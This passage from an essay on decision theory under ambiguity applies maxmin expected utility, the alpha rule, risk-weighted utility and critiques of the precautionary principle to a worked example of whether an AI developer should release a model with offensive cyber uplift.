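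How cautious the rule is depends on C, the set of probability distributions used. If C contains one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected value. If C contains every possible distribution, one of them makes the worst state certain, and the rule becomes maximin. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out this connection to Wald's work.

They derive the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One condition, about hedging, is that a person who is indifferent between two bets must find a mixture of them at least as good as either. Someone might be indifferent between $100 on black and $100 on yellow, since either colour might be missing. Putting $50 on each gives a known chance of 60 in 90 of winning $50, because fewer black balls means more yellow ones.

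To apply the rule to the release example, we hold the probability of the overtaken state at 0.2 and let h, the probability of the harmful state, range from 0.05 to 0.40. The upper end is higher than the 0.30 used so far because trials estimate offensive uplift imprecisely.

| Option | Expected value at h = 0.05 | Expected value at h = 0.40 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 38 | −18 | −18 |
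| Defenders first | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Withholding | −16 | −16 | −16 |

Defenders-first release scores highest by a wide margin. If the developer could not vet defenders, the rule would favour withholding over general release, but only by 2 points. General release would score higher than withholding if the upper end were below about 0.39, as it was with the earlier value of 0.30.

Unlike maximin, the rule limits the influence of far-fetched states. If every admissible distribution assigns a probability of at most one in a million to a loss of 10,000, that loss lowers an option's score by no more than about 0.01.

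### Giving the better cases some weight

Many people find it too pessimistic to look only at the lowest expected value. A common compromise, the alpha rule, mixes the two ends of the range:

score = α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value)

The weight α runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the rule is maxmin expected utility, and at 0 it uses only the most favourable probabilities. (Some writers attach α to the best case instead, which reverses its meaning.) With h between 0.05 and 0.40, general release scores 38 − 56α and defenders-first release scores 25 − 21α, so general release scores higher only when α is below about 0.37.

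A developer that weights the two ends of the range equally would therefore choose defenders-first release, by 14.5 to 10. This is odd, since the original estimate of h, 0.10, favours general release. The choice differs because equal weights amount to using the midpoint, 0.225, however strongly the evidence supports a lower figure.

Ellsberg's own rule doesn't have this flaw, because it takes a weighted average of the lowest expected value and the expected value at the best estimate. The weight on the best estimate, ρ, is the decision-maker's confidence in it. At h = 0.10, general release is worth 30 and defenders-first release 22, and the rule selects general release if ρ is above about 0.73. As evidence accumulates, ρ rises towards 1 and the rule approaches ordinary expected value. A developer that has a reasonable best estimate should probably prefer this version.

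In *Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Farber (2012) recommends the alpha rule to regulators under the name "α-precautionary principle". Officials would have to decide on the best plausible case, the worst plausible case, and how pessimistic to be in balancing them. Farber thinks politicians and the public can understand these questions, whereas technical analysis tends to hide value judgements in its calculations.

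The principle supports different responses to climate change and nanotechnology. For climate change, Farber supposes a worst case that destroys $1,000 trillion and a best case that gains $1 trillion. Even if α is only 0.01, inaction costs about $9 trillion (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1), which would justify a serious investment in cutting emissions. Nanotechnology might bring better cancer treatments and clean water, but also unknown dangers. Farber therefore wouldn't block its development, but supports safety research and limits on public exposure until more is known.

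A model that finds software flaws is more like nanotechnology, because it could bring large benefits as well as harms, but a model whose main new ability was designing pathogens might be more like climate change.

Farber defines the rule in terms of expected values but applies it to the climate using extreme outcomes, and the two versions can give different answers. If α weights the best and worst payoffs in the release table, withholding beats general release once α passes 0.75. If it weights the highest and lowest expected values, withholding needs an α above 0.96. With extreme outcomes, α must also stand in for a probability, so a sensible value is harder to choose.

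The smooth model, which Klibanoff and colleagues proposed in 2005, uses the whole range instead of its ends. The decision-maker gives each candidate distribution a weight and marks an option down if its expected value varies a lot between them. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, present a special case:

score = −ξ × ln Σ wᵢ × exp(−Uᵢ / ξ)

Here Uᵢ is the option's expected value under candidate i, wᵢ is the weight on that candidate, and a smaller ξ means stronger ambiguity aversion. Suppose the only candidates for h are 0.05, with a weight of 6/7, and 0.40, with a weight of 1/7, so that their weighted average is 0.10. When ξ is 100, general release scores higher, at 27.8 to 21.7. When ξ is 20, defenders-first release scores higher, at 20.3 to 14.7. The model responds gradually to new evidence, but it requires weights on the candidate probabilities, which a developer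 that can't choose a figure for h may find just as hard to choose.

### Caution when the odds are known

Ambiguity aversion is different from a dislike of gambling, though people often confuse the two. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which concerns what to do when the probabilities are unclear, from risk avoidance. Risk avoidance means giving worse outcomes more than their proportional weight, even when the probabilities are exact.

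Buchak's formula for risk avoidance starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement. With the original probabilities, general release brings at least −100 for certain, a 0.9 chance of 90 points more, and a 0.7 chance of a further 70. Its expected value is −100 + 0.9 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 30, as before. A risk-avoidant person gives the improvements less weight, for instance by squaring their probabilities:

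−100 + 0.81 × 90 + 0.49 × 70 = 7.2

The same calculation gives 15.4 for defenders-first release and −28.8 for withholding. A risk-avoidant developer could therefore choose defenders-first release even if it knew every probability exactly. An ambiguity-averse developer with the same knowledge would face no ambiguity and would choose general release.

This affects how long a restriction should last. If further tests established that h was 0.10, an ambiguity-averse developer would no longer have a reason to hold back, but a risk-avoidant one still would. A company that delays a release because its estimates are imprecise should therefore be able to say what evidence would end the delay.

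A person can also have both attitudes. Buchak combines them by calculating the risk-weighted score under each admissible distribution and then mixing the lowest and highest scores. If a developer counts only the lowest, general release scores −56.4, defenders-first release −10.4 and withholding −28.8. Withholding now beats general release by about 28 points instead of 2, so most of its advantage over general release comes from risk avoidance.

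In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion. That seems right for many objections to AI releases. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose hospitals to a 10% chance of disaster probably wouldn't be reassured to learn that the chance is exactly 10%.

### When both sides are ambiguous

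So far, the calculations have treated the probability of the overtaken state as exactly 0.2. This is hard to justify, since a developer that can't predict the effects of its own model knows even less about its rivals' unreleased ones. Let o, the probability of the overtaken state, run from 0.05 to 0.60, while h still runs from 0.05 to 0.40. The expected values are:

- general release: 60 − 160h − 70o
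- defenders first: 30 − 60h − 10o
- withholding: −80o

The table compares the results with those for ambiguity about h alone.

| Option | Lowest, only h ambiguous | Lowest, both ambiguous | Highest, both ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | −18 | −46 | 48.5 |
| Defenders first | 4 | 0 | 26.5 |
| Withholding | −16 | −48 | −4 |

Defenders-first release loses only 4 points and still ranks first, while general release and withholding swap ranks. If defenders-first release is unavailable, a developer that considers only the ambiguity about attackers should withhold its model, and one that considers both kinds of ambiguity should release it generally.

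Maxmin expected utility penalises ambiguity wherever it occurs. Ambiguity about h lowers the score of general release and has no effect on withholding. Ambiguity about o lowers both scores, but lowers withholding's more. Withholding therefore scores higher than general release only if offence is the more ambiguous side. If the upper end for h stays at 0.40, general release scores higher once the upper end for o passes 0.40. With both ranges in place, the alpha rule also ranks general release above withholding at every value of α, but ranks it above defenders-first release only when α is below about 0.32.

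The 2-point margin between −46 and −48 is too small to matter much by itself. It also depends on the extreme case in which h is 0.40, o is 0.60 and the favourable state has zero probability. If the developer is confident that the favourable state has a probability of at least 0.2, h and o can't both take those values, so the lowest value of general release rises to −32, while withholding stays at −48. The developer therefore needs to consider which combinations of probabilities are credible, as well as the range for each one. Buchak makes the related point that splitting a donation between two charities reduces ambiguity only if their chances of success constrain each other.

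### The pull of the default

The effects of withholding a model are also ambiguous, which is easy to forget because withholding feels like doing nothing. Ellsberg notes that ambiguity-averse rules tend to favour familiar strategies over new ones because people think they know the risks of what they already do, though he adds that they may be deceiving themselves. A developer that has always kept its strongest models private may think it knows what will happen if it keeps another one private.

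*Better difference-making views* criticises the related habit of judging each option by the difference it makes compared with a default. The default then scores 0, with no ambiguity, however dangerous it is. The table gives each option's lowest score when both h and o are ambiguous, first for the total outcome and then for the gain over each of two defaults.

| Option | Total outcome | Gain over withholding | Gain over general release |
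|---|---|---|---|
| General release | −46 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Defenders first | 0 | 9.5 | −22 |
| Withholding | −48 | 0 | −58 |

General release again loses to withholding when withholding is the default, but it beats even defenders-first release when it is itself the default. The payoffs and probabilities are the same in all three columns, so only the choice of default changes the ranking. People harmed by an attack are unlikely to care which option the developer regarded as normal, which is a good reason to judge the total outcome.

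### Does thin evidence justify pessimism?

Ellsberg imagines a cautious person defending ambiguity aversion. This person says that their best guess might change almost hourly, while the lowest reasonable expected value seems more solid. A critic objects that the best guess already includes the bad possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. The cautious person replies that the best guess is good enough for betting pennies, but that when the stakes are high, it is also sensible to ask how much one might expect to lose.

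The reply is a good reason to look at the whole range, but a weaker reason to favour the low end, since thin evidence can be wrong in either direction. Ellsberg's cautious person offers a practical test: the rule should lead to options whose expected value varies little across the range, without giving up much at the best estimate. Defenders-first release passes this test. When only h is ambiguous, its expected value varies by 21 points, compared with 56 for general release, and it gives up 8 points at the best estimate. Withholding fails the test because it gives up 46 points at the best estimate.

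Pessimism makes more sense against an opponent. If someone who wants the player to lose fills the urn after hearing the bet, a bet on black will win nothing, while a bet on red will still have a one in three chance of winning. Ellsberg mentions that people may suspect the experimenter of rigging the urn, and he lists an unfamiliar opponent's tactics among things likely to be ambiguous.

Attackers behave somewhat like this hostile experimenter, so a model's average performance in tests may understate the danger. But a developer that knows this can raise its estimate of h and still use ordinary expected value. It needs a special rule only if it can't tell how far to raise the estimate.

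The argument also applies more strongly to h than to o, because rivals don't usually time their launches to catch someone else's users unprepared. This is probably the best reason to be more pessimistic about offence than about being overtaken. But it has limits, because attackers will also search for the most damaging uses of a rival's model once it has spread.

### Choosing for other people

Another argument for caution is that the developer is gambling with other people's safety. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes that someone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. In Buchak's example, the driver of a carpool discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver can have them repaired without asking the passengers, even if this makes everyone late, but needs their permission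 to drive them without working seatbelts.

This duty has an upper limit, which maximin exceeds. Buchak suggests, tentatively, that the most cautious reasonable person gives the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. Raising each probability to the power of 2.5 in Buchak's formula gives roughly this weighting.

With the original probabilities, general release then scores about −2, defenders-first release 13 and withholding −34. If h is 0.40, the scores are about −68, −15 and −34. Duties to third parties can therefore justify much more caution than expected value does, but in this example they never justify withholding over defenders-first release, because the people whom withholding leaves exposed are also third parties.

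Buchak's principle covers known probabilities and leaves open what a group should do when the probabilities are imprecise. One could extend it by assuming that strangers are as ambiguity-averse as a reasonable person can be, but this would need a separate argument, because someone who hates large losses might not mind imprecise odds. Buchak also admits to not knowing why people can complain that a decision was too risky but not that it was too cautious. This asymmetry seems natural with seatbelts, where caution means arriving late, but less so when caution could leave a hospital without a tool for finding its own weaknesses.

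### Who sets the range and the weight?

Under maxmin expected utility, the choice depends entirely on the ends of the probability range, which often have the least evidence behind them. If the upper end for h moves from 0.38 to 0.40, with o fixed at 0.2, withholding overtakes general release. A developer can therefore influence the result through its choice of experts, leaving out the most pessimistic one if it wants to launch or adding a more pessimistic one if it wants to keep the model to itself.

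Hansen and Sargent recommend using statistics to limit which probabilities the decision-maker considers. Suppose that 2 out of 20 comparable releases were harmful. The usual 95% confidence interval for the harmful share runs from about 0.01 to 0.32, and with that range general release beats withholding. A 99.9% interval extends to about 0.47, and with that range withholding beats general release. Statistics alone can't determine which confidence level to use, though defenders-first release is the best option at both levels.

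Intervals like these also assume that the old releases resemble the new one. Hansen and Sargent distinguish ambiguity about which of several models to trust from the possibility that a model is wrong in an unknown way. A new ability may make the record of the previous 20 releases misleading, and the developer can't detect this from a confidence level calculated from that record. The developer has to widen the range by judgement, and it should record its reasons before it sees which option the wider range favours.

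The weight α needs a similar safeguard. Farber suggests that an oversight body, such as the White House budget office, could publish benchmark values and review any agency that departs from them. Experience, and studies of how people handle ambiguity, might narrow the range of acceptable values. A benchmark would stop an organisation from choosing an optimistic α for its own products and a pessimistic one for everyone else's, though it wouldn't prove that any α was correct.

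An exact α is often unnecessary, because break-even analysis works here too. In the example, anyone who gives the worst case at least as much weight as the best should choose defenders-first release, whether or not o is ambiguous. If that option is unavailable, they should prefer withholding to general release only if their α is above 0.96 and they believe the chance of being overtaken is known to be 0.2.

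## Are these rules incoherent?

A rule can be sensible for one decision and still be inconsistent across several. Critics argue that the precautionary principle conflicts with basic conditions on preferences, and that ambiguity aversion makes people abandon their own plans and can make them pay to avoid free information. A developer that publishes its release rule in advance avoids some of these problems, but not all.

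### Peterson's theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that the precautionary principle can't serve as a rule for choosing between options. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out the proof's four conditions. An outcome counts as "fatal" if it is bad enough to call for precaution. The decision-maker can judge that one outcome is more likely than another, but doesn't need exact probabilities.

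- Precaution: if option X is more likely than option Y to end in a fatal outcome, Y is better, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
- Archimedes: a better chance of a good outcome, at the expense of a mediocre one, can exactly offset some non-negligible rise in the likelihood of a fatal outcome.
- Dominance: if X turns out at least as well as Y in every state, nobody should prefer Y.
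- Total order: the decision-maker can rank any two options, never prefers each of two options to the other, and prefers X to Z whenever they prefer X to Y and Y to Z. This last requirement is transitivity.

Peterson proved that no set of preferences meets all four conditions and concluded that precaution is the one to give up, because the other three look reasonable.

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) gives a short proof of a stronger result, which assumes neither dominance nor a complete ranking. The proof also uses a weaker Archimedean condition, which requires the benefit to at least make up for the extra danger but not to balance it exactly.

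The proof uses a chain of small steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can loosen a model's misuse filter three times. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% with the strictest filter. Each loosening adds one percentage point but lets many more hospitals and companies use the model, and the developer finds each one worthwhile. By transitivity, the loosest version is at least as good as the strictest. But if a difference of three points is large enough to trigger the precaution condition, the strictest version is better than the loosest, which contradicts the previous conclusion. Stefánsson proves that anyone who accepts small increases in danger for a benefit, but refuses every large one, will face a chain like this.

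Real developers could drift in the same way, since it is natural to compare each release with the previous one. Comparing every version with the strictest one would stop the drift, but the developer would then have to refuse the third step, even though it looks just as worthwhile as the first two.

Peterson also proved a theorem about a cruder rule, which ranks options only by their total chance of a fatal outcome. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Rush Stewart reduces the conflict to one between this rule and the principle that making a worse outcome less likely is an improvement. Suppose one release plan has a 3% chance of a regional disaster and a 1% chance of a global one, while another has a 1% chance of a regional disaster and a 3% chance of a global one. The crude rule treats the plans as equal because both have a 4% chance of disaster, but the first is clearly better.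 A policy with a single "catastrophic" category would have the same flaw unless it also compared the severity of the catastrophes.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but rejects some of the assumptions. One is that a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes before comparing them. Many writers think precaution matters most when nobody can do this, as when industry used chlorofluorocarbons before anyone knew that they damaged the ozone layer. An AI developer is in a similar position with harms that nobody has thought of. Stefánsson agrees that the theorem doesn't cover such cases, but replies that nobody has yet found a plausible, precise rule for them, precautionary or otherwise. So the objection helps the precautionary principle mainly in cases where the principle is too vague to rank the options.

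Boyer-Kassem's objection to the Archimedean condition is stronger. Peterson introduced the condition for this theorem, and it isn't part of standard decision theory. It assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for a higher chance of catastrophe, which a strict believer in precaution denies. In Boyer-Kassem's view, the theorem therefore shows only that two opposed views conflict. It may also be unfair to weigh an economic gain for some people against the deaths of others. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that, without numbers, nobody could say exactly how much benefit would offset a given rise in danger.

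Stefánsson's weaker condition meets Steel's objection because it doesn't require an exact balance. It also allows for values that people can't measure on one scale. Someone may be unable to compare a life with slightly more freedom with one with slightly more pleasure, yet still be sure that a great deal of pleasure is worth a small loss of freedom. Stefánsson thinks refusing every trade-off is too implausible, and uses AI research as an example. Most people support it despite warnings of catastrophe, because it promises better medical diagnoses and fewer road deaths.

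Stewart's version of this theorem assumes even less, only that an option with a substantially higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable in at least one case. This makes the theorem's conclusion hard to avoid, but also close to a restatement of its assumptions, since the precaution condition rules out exactly such cases. The theorem supports Boyer-Kassem's view that the conflict is direct, and shows that appealing to incommensurable values doesn't remove it. A developer that would ever accept a substantially higher chance of catastrophe in return for a benefit therefore can't also follow Peterson's version of precaution.

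Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that this version compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each option. In the example, a repair team can try to fix a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. Suppose method Y kills the team in one state, which has a 12% probability, and method X kills it in five other states, each with a probability of about 5%. Peterson's condition compares 12% with 5% and ranks X above Y, although X is about twice as likely to kill the team. If an analyst merges the five states into one, the condition ranks Y above X.

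Stefánsson replies that the analyst should merge them, because they have the same outcomes, and that Peterson's condition applies only where each option has one fatal outcome. A full precautionary principle must still give a sensible answer in those simple cases, so the theorem remains a problem for it. This seems right, but many release decisions are not so simple. A model might help with phishing, attacks on power grids and the design of pathogens, and a rule based only on the most likely of these would be poor.

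### A fixed limit on danger

A developer could avoid the chain of small steps by setting a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe. Any option within the limit then counts as better than any option above it, even if their chances differ only slightly. Stefánsson shows that this rule can satisfy transitivity, but it creates a problem when a decision has several parts.

Suppose a regulator allows a model if it adds no more than 1% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Three developers apply, and each model adds 0.4%. The regulator approves each one, and the total comes to about 1.2%. It would have refused the three models if it had considered them together. This can happen even if the models don't interact. In Stefánsson's example, a planner approves farm chemicals one at a time, and could be sure of avoiding the problem only by considering every chemical that anyone might ever submit.

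AI companies and regulators mostly assess one model at a time, as under the EU Code of Practice, so this problem matters more in practice than Peterson's original theorem. An industry-wide limit would deal with the accumulation, but someone would have to divide it up. If the first applicants used it all, a later model with much larger benefits for defenders would have to wait.

Another approach is to apply trade-offs and precaution one after the other. Stewart describes a rule that keeps only the options that are best under at least one admissible set of probabilities, then applies maxmin expected utility to them. In the release example, with the probability of the harmful state between 0.05 and 0.40 and that of the overtaken state fixed at 0.2, withholding is never best, so the rule removes it. Defenders-first release then beats general release. The philosopher Paul Bartha and colleagues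 reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. Their version will suit people who think no benefit can justify a catastrophe, but it still needs a threshold for how likely a catastrophe must be before it counts.

### When learning reverses a plan

The argument that ambiguity aversion is incoherent starts with the sure-thing principle, an axiom in Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Under this principle, if two options have the same result when some event doesn't happen, a person should choose between them based only on their results if it does.

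The usual bets on Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones violate this principle. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow makes both bets win if the ball is yellow, so under the principle it shouldn't change which one they prefer.

Now suppose that a player has bet $100 on "black or yellow" and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If the urn contains b black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + b). Since b can be anything from 0 to 60, the ranges change as follows:

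| Colour | Chance before | Chance after learning "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Yellow | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |

If the prize is $100, the lowest expected value before the news was $67 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow". Afterwards, "black or yellow" can win only on black, so its lowest expected value falls to $0, while that of "red or yellow" is still $33. A player who uses maxmin expected utility now wants to switch to "red or yellow". If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won and the choice wouldn't have mattered. The player therefore prefers "black or yellow" beforehand while knowing that no possible news would give a reason to prefer it afterwards.

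Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that sticking to the plan leads to another absurdity. Suppose a player can pay a fee before the draw so that yellow wins $100 instead of nothing. The player then hears whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black. A player who pays the fee is in effect choosing between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and so plans to bet on black. A player who doesn't pay is choosing between red and black, and so plans to bet on red. If both keep to their plans once they hear the ball isn't yellow, they bet on different colours because of a fee that no longer affects the prizes. Economists call this honouring a sunk cost and teach that it is a mistake.

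Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that people facing ambiguity can fully have any two of three attractive things, but not all three: (1) holding any attitude to ambiguity they like, (2) deciding at each point only by what can still happen, and (3) carrying out the plans they made. Someone who gives up the second will sometimes let past choices matter, and someone who gives up the third will sometimes want to change plans. Siniscalchi sees both as consistent ways to handle ambiguity. The most popular approach in applied economics restricts which attitudes to ambiguity people may have, so that they change plans less often.

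Maximin avoids strict reversals of this kind. Suppose two plans have the same payoff unless some event happens, and maximin ranks one plan higher. The lower-ranked plan's worst payoff must then be among those possible if the event happens, so maximin still ranks that plan lower once it has happened. Free information can't lower the best guaranteed payoff either. But this consistency comes from ignoring probabilities altogether, so it is a weak reason to adopt the rule.

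### Paying to avoid a free test

A player who foresees a change of mind may want to avoid the news that would cause it. In the urn example, "black or yellow" is worth at least $67 if the player bets and learns nothing more. If the player will learn whether the ball is yellow and can then switch, they will end up betting on "red or yellow", which is worth only $33 in advance. The player would therefore pay up to $33 not to be told. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would consider this irrational.

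Information can even widen a range of probabilities no matter what the information is, an effect called dilation. For example, someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin with an unknown bias, and hides both. The chance that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 1/2. A friend then looks and reports that the coins match. Now the fair coin shows heads only if the second coin does, and the chance of that could be anything from 0 to 1. If the friend had reported that the coins differ, the fair coin would show heads only if the second coin showed tails, and the range would be just as wide.

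Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if the fair coin shows heads. Before the report, buying the ticket gains $10 on average. After either report, the lowest expected value of buying it is a loss of $40, so a player who follows maxmin expected utility refuses it. This player would therefore pay up to $10 to stop the friend from reporting.

Siniscalchi argues that such a player pays to be bound by the earlier decision, not to avoid information itself. Ignorance is just one way to be bound, and if the player could commit to buying the ticket whatever the friend reported, the report would do no harm. Likewise, a player who could commit to "black or yellow" in the urn example would have no reason to avoid learning whether the ball was yellow.

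### Should a developer run another uplift test?

The same thing could happen to a developer. Suppose it has good reason to use the original probabilities, including 0.10 for the harmful state, so general release is worth 30 and defenders-first release is worth 22. The developer could run a new test of how well the model carries out attacks, with strong and weak results equally likely.

Nobody knows how to interpret the result. A strong performance may mean that the model is dangerous or that it has skills that help defenders even more, while a weak one may be reassuring or may show only that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. Suppose the probability of the harmful state could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20 after a strong result. The probabilities after the two results must average 0.10, so the probability after a weak result could also be anywhere from 0 to 0.20.

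At 0.20, general release is worth 14 and defenders-first release is worth 16. A developer that uses maxmin expected utility would therefore choose defenders-first release after either result. Before the test, that choice is worth 22, compared with 30 for general release without a test. The developer would give up to 8 points to avoid a free test.

It could instead commit to general release whatever the test found, which would keep the 30 points but make the test irrelevant to the decision. A plan to restrict access only after a strong result would be worth between 21 and 31, depending on what a strong result means. It would be better to find out what the results mean before running the test, for example by trying it on older models with a known record of misuse. If that showed that a strong result raised the probability to 0.20 and a weak one lowered it to 0, the plan would be worth 31, which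 is slightly better than running no test.

Dilation is probably not a common reason to avoid uplift tests. It requires a developer that starts with a fairly precise estimate and a test that could point in either direction. Most developers start with a wide range, which a test is more likely to narrow. A developer that skips a test is more likely worried about cost, delay or an embarrassing result. Regulators and developers of similar models can also use the results, so a regulator has good reason to require a useful test even if the developer would prefer not to know.

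### Must probabilities be sharp?

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, attacks the use of ranges itself. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%, and cares only about money. They know that they will be offered two bets, one right after the other:

| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

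Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. But if the person judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value, which is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B, they refuse both and gain nothing. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one. Anyone who assigns rain a single probability would do so, because bet A is attractive when that probability is below 60% and bet B when it is above 40%.

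Elga considers and rejects several ways to keep the ranges without refusing both bets. Using the midpoint of the range gives exact betting odds, so it is hard to see why the person shouldn't have an exact probability. A person who refuses bet A could narrow the range and become more confident of rain, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. A person could also refuse bet A while planning to accept bet B. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money has no reason to follow that plan, since bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered bet A first. He makes the same objection to a rule that forbids refusing both bets but permits refusing either one.

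But the person could look ahead. Someone who has already taken bet A can take bet B and be sure of $5, or refuse it and keep a risky bet with a lowest expected value of −$5. They will therefore take bet B, and knowing this in advance, they should take bet A as well. Maxmin expected utility leads to the guaranteed $5 as long as the person considers both bets together, and they don't need to change their beliefs or bind themselves to a plan. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, a reply to Elga, begins by arguing for ranges of probabilities on the grounds that a single probability represents agnosticism badly.

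Looking ahead doesn't solve every problem, and in the urn example it makes the player pay to avoid information. Still, Elga's bets illustrate the danger of judging related decisions one at a time. Suppose releasing a model would produce a net loss of 10 if it helped attackers more than defenders and a net gain of 15 otherwise, while an emergency patching programme would gain 15 in the first case and lose 10 in the second. A cautious developer might reject both if it considered them separately, although doing both would guarantee a gain of 5.

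### Are the axioms binding?

These arguments show that ambiguity aversion has drawbacks, but they prove it irrational only if people have to accept the axioms. Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose calling a choice rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone explains its consequences. People who judge a detailed story more likely than one part of it are usually embarrassed when someone points out the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people who make Ellsberg's choices should feel the same way when they see how those choices affect later decisions. They suspect the choices come from a habit that works against opponents who can rig the odds, but that people also apply to an urn nobody has rigged.

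Siniscalchi accepts the test but disagrees about the result, arguing that if people understand the consequences and keep their preferences, critics who still object are only expressing a preference of their own. Savage stood by Ellsberg's choices, which is some evidence for this view. But Savage had considered the simple bets, and a person might be happy with those and still dislike paying $33 to avoid a piece of news.

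Other defenders question the standard that ambiguity aversion fails to meet. Hill (2020) argues that theorists have misstated the requirement to keep to one's plans, and that a better version removes both the conflict and the obstacle to using ambiguity models in policy. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion haven't shown that Ellsberg's choices are rational. Nehring thinks people should look for robust options instead of avoiding ambiguity, and that robust choices may reasonably depend on which other options are available. On that view, it would be reasonable for minimax regret's ranking to change when someone adds an option.

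A developer makes decisions for other people, who need to know what it will do and may suffer if it changes its mind. Their reliance is the strongest reason to care about consistency in a public decision, so the developer can't settle the matter by reporting that it feels no embarrassment.

### A release rule fixed in advance

A published rule can supply the commitment that Siniscalchi's player lacks. Suppose a developer announces that vetted defenders will have a model for 90 days before general release, and specifies which test results would shorten or extend that period. The developer has then chosen a whole plan before seeing any result that might lead it to switch. If the rule also requires the tests, the developer can't protect its plan by skipping them. The charges about reversed plans and unwanted information are therefore much weaker against a developer bound by such a rule than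 against one that decides again after every test.

Elga's objection to planning is also weaker here. The person in the betting example loses nothing by breaking a plan, but hospitals may schedule their repairs around a 90-day head start, and a regulator may penalise a company that cuts it short. These are ordinary reasons to keep a promise, and a past decision can matter without any sunk cost fallacy when other people have acted on it.

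However, the rule has to be difficult to change. A company that can rewrite its policy the week before a launch has only stated its current intentions. Anthropic has already replaced one such promise, about the absolute risk from its models. A revision may be justified, but if it applies only to later models, the company can't use it to escape an inconvenient result.

Publishing a rule does not resolve those conflicts that Peterson and Stefánsson identified, because the conflicts arise from how the rule ranks options. A company could announce every loosening of its filter in advance and still end up with a version it would have rejected at the start. To prevent this, the rule needs a fixed baseline for comparison and a limit on the total danger from all the company's models. Only a regulator or an agreement between companies could extend that limit to the whole industry.

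Peterson's theorem doesn't apply to the weak precautionary principle, because the principle doesn't rank the options. Peterson suggests using precaution to guide beliefs instead of actions. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* explains that this means preferring false alarms to missed dangers and considering the views of all the experts. A developer could follow this advice when estimating offensive uplift, but would still need a separate rule for deciding whether to release the model.

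Commitment does the most harm when something happens that the rule doesn't cover. If a rival published a comparable model on day 10 of the 90 days, making general users wait another 80 could leave them exposed for no good reason. The developer could list events like this in advance and let an outside body decide whether an unlisted one is serious enough to reopen the decision. This would allow some reversals, but the developer couldn't make them alone.

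## Does precaution forbid every option?

Another objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it contradicts itself within a single decision. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some danger. He developed the argument in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* entry quotes the book's definition of the strong principle, under which a possible risk to health, safety or the environment requires regulation even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

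### Sunstein's paralysis argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that may cause serious harm, even if the evidence for the harm is speculative.
2. Precautions, including bans and delays, may themselves cause serious harm.
3. Therefore, the strong principle forbids those precautions too.

If doing nothing may also cause serious harm, no permitted option remains.

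Most of Sunstein's examples support the second premise. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs, but they also keep good drugs from patients who might have lived. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US government considered lowering the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, the head of its environmental agency worried that the cost would force local water companies to close and leave people to dig wells with even more arsenic. Spending money may also lead to deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. By one disputed estimate, every $7.25 million in regulatory costs leads to one death, so a $200 million rule might lead to almost 30.

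The example closest to an AI release is the US Navy's exercises at sea, which may harm marine mammals. Suspending the exercises would protect the animals but might leave the country less prepared for an attack.

The first premise is easier to dispute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the argument call it a straw man, because most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Steel supports the second point with historical evidence that governments often responded to real threats far too late, whereas many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved no regulation at all, or only a mild measure such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. These points weaken Sunstein's argument as a general objection, but they don't settle any particular decision, and some decisions do have a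 serious danger on each side.

### Manson's invented catastrophes

The philosopher Neil Manson criticized a version of the precautionary principle under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe requires a remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward, however unlikely, outweighs any finite loss. A standard reply is that there might also be a god who punishes believers, and this possibility cancels the reason to believe.

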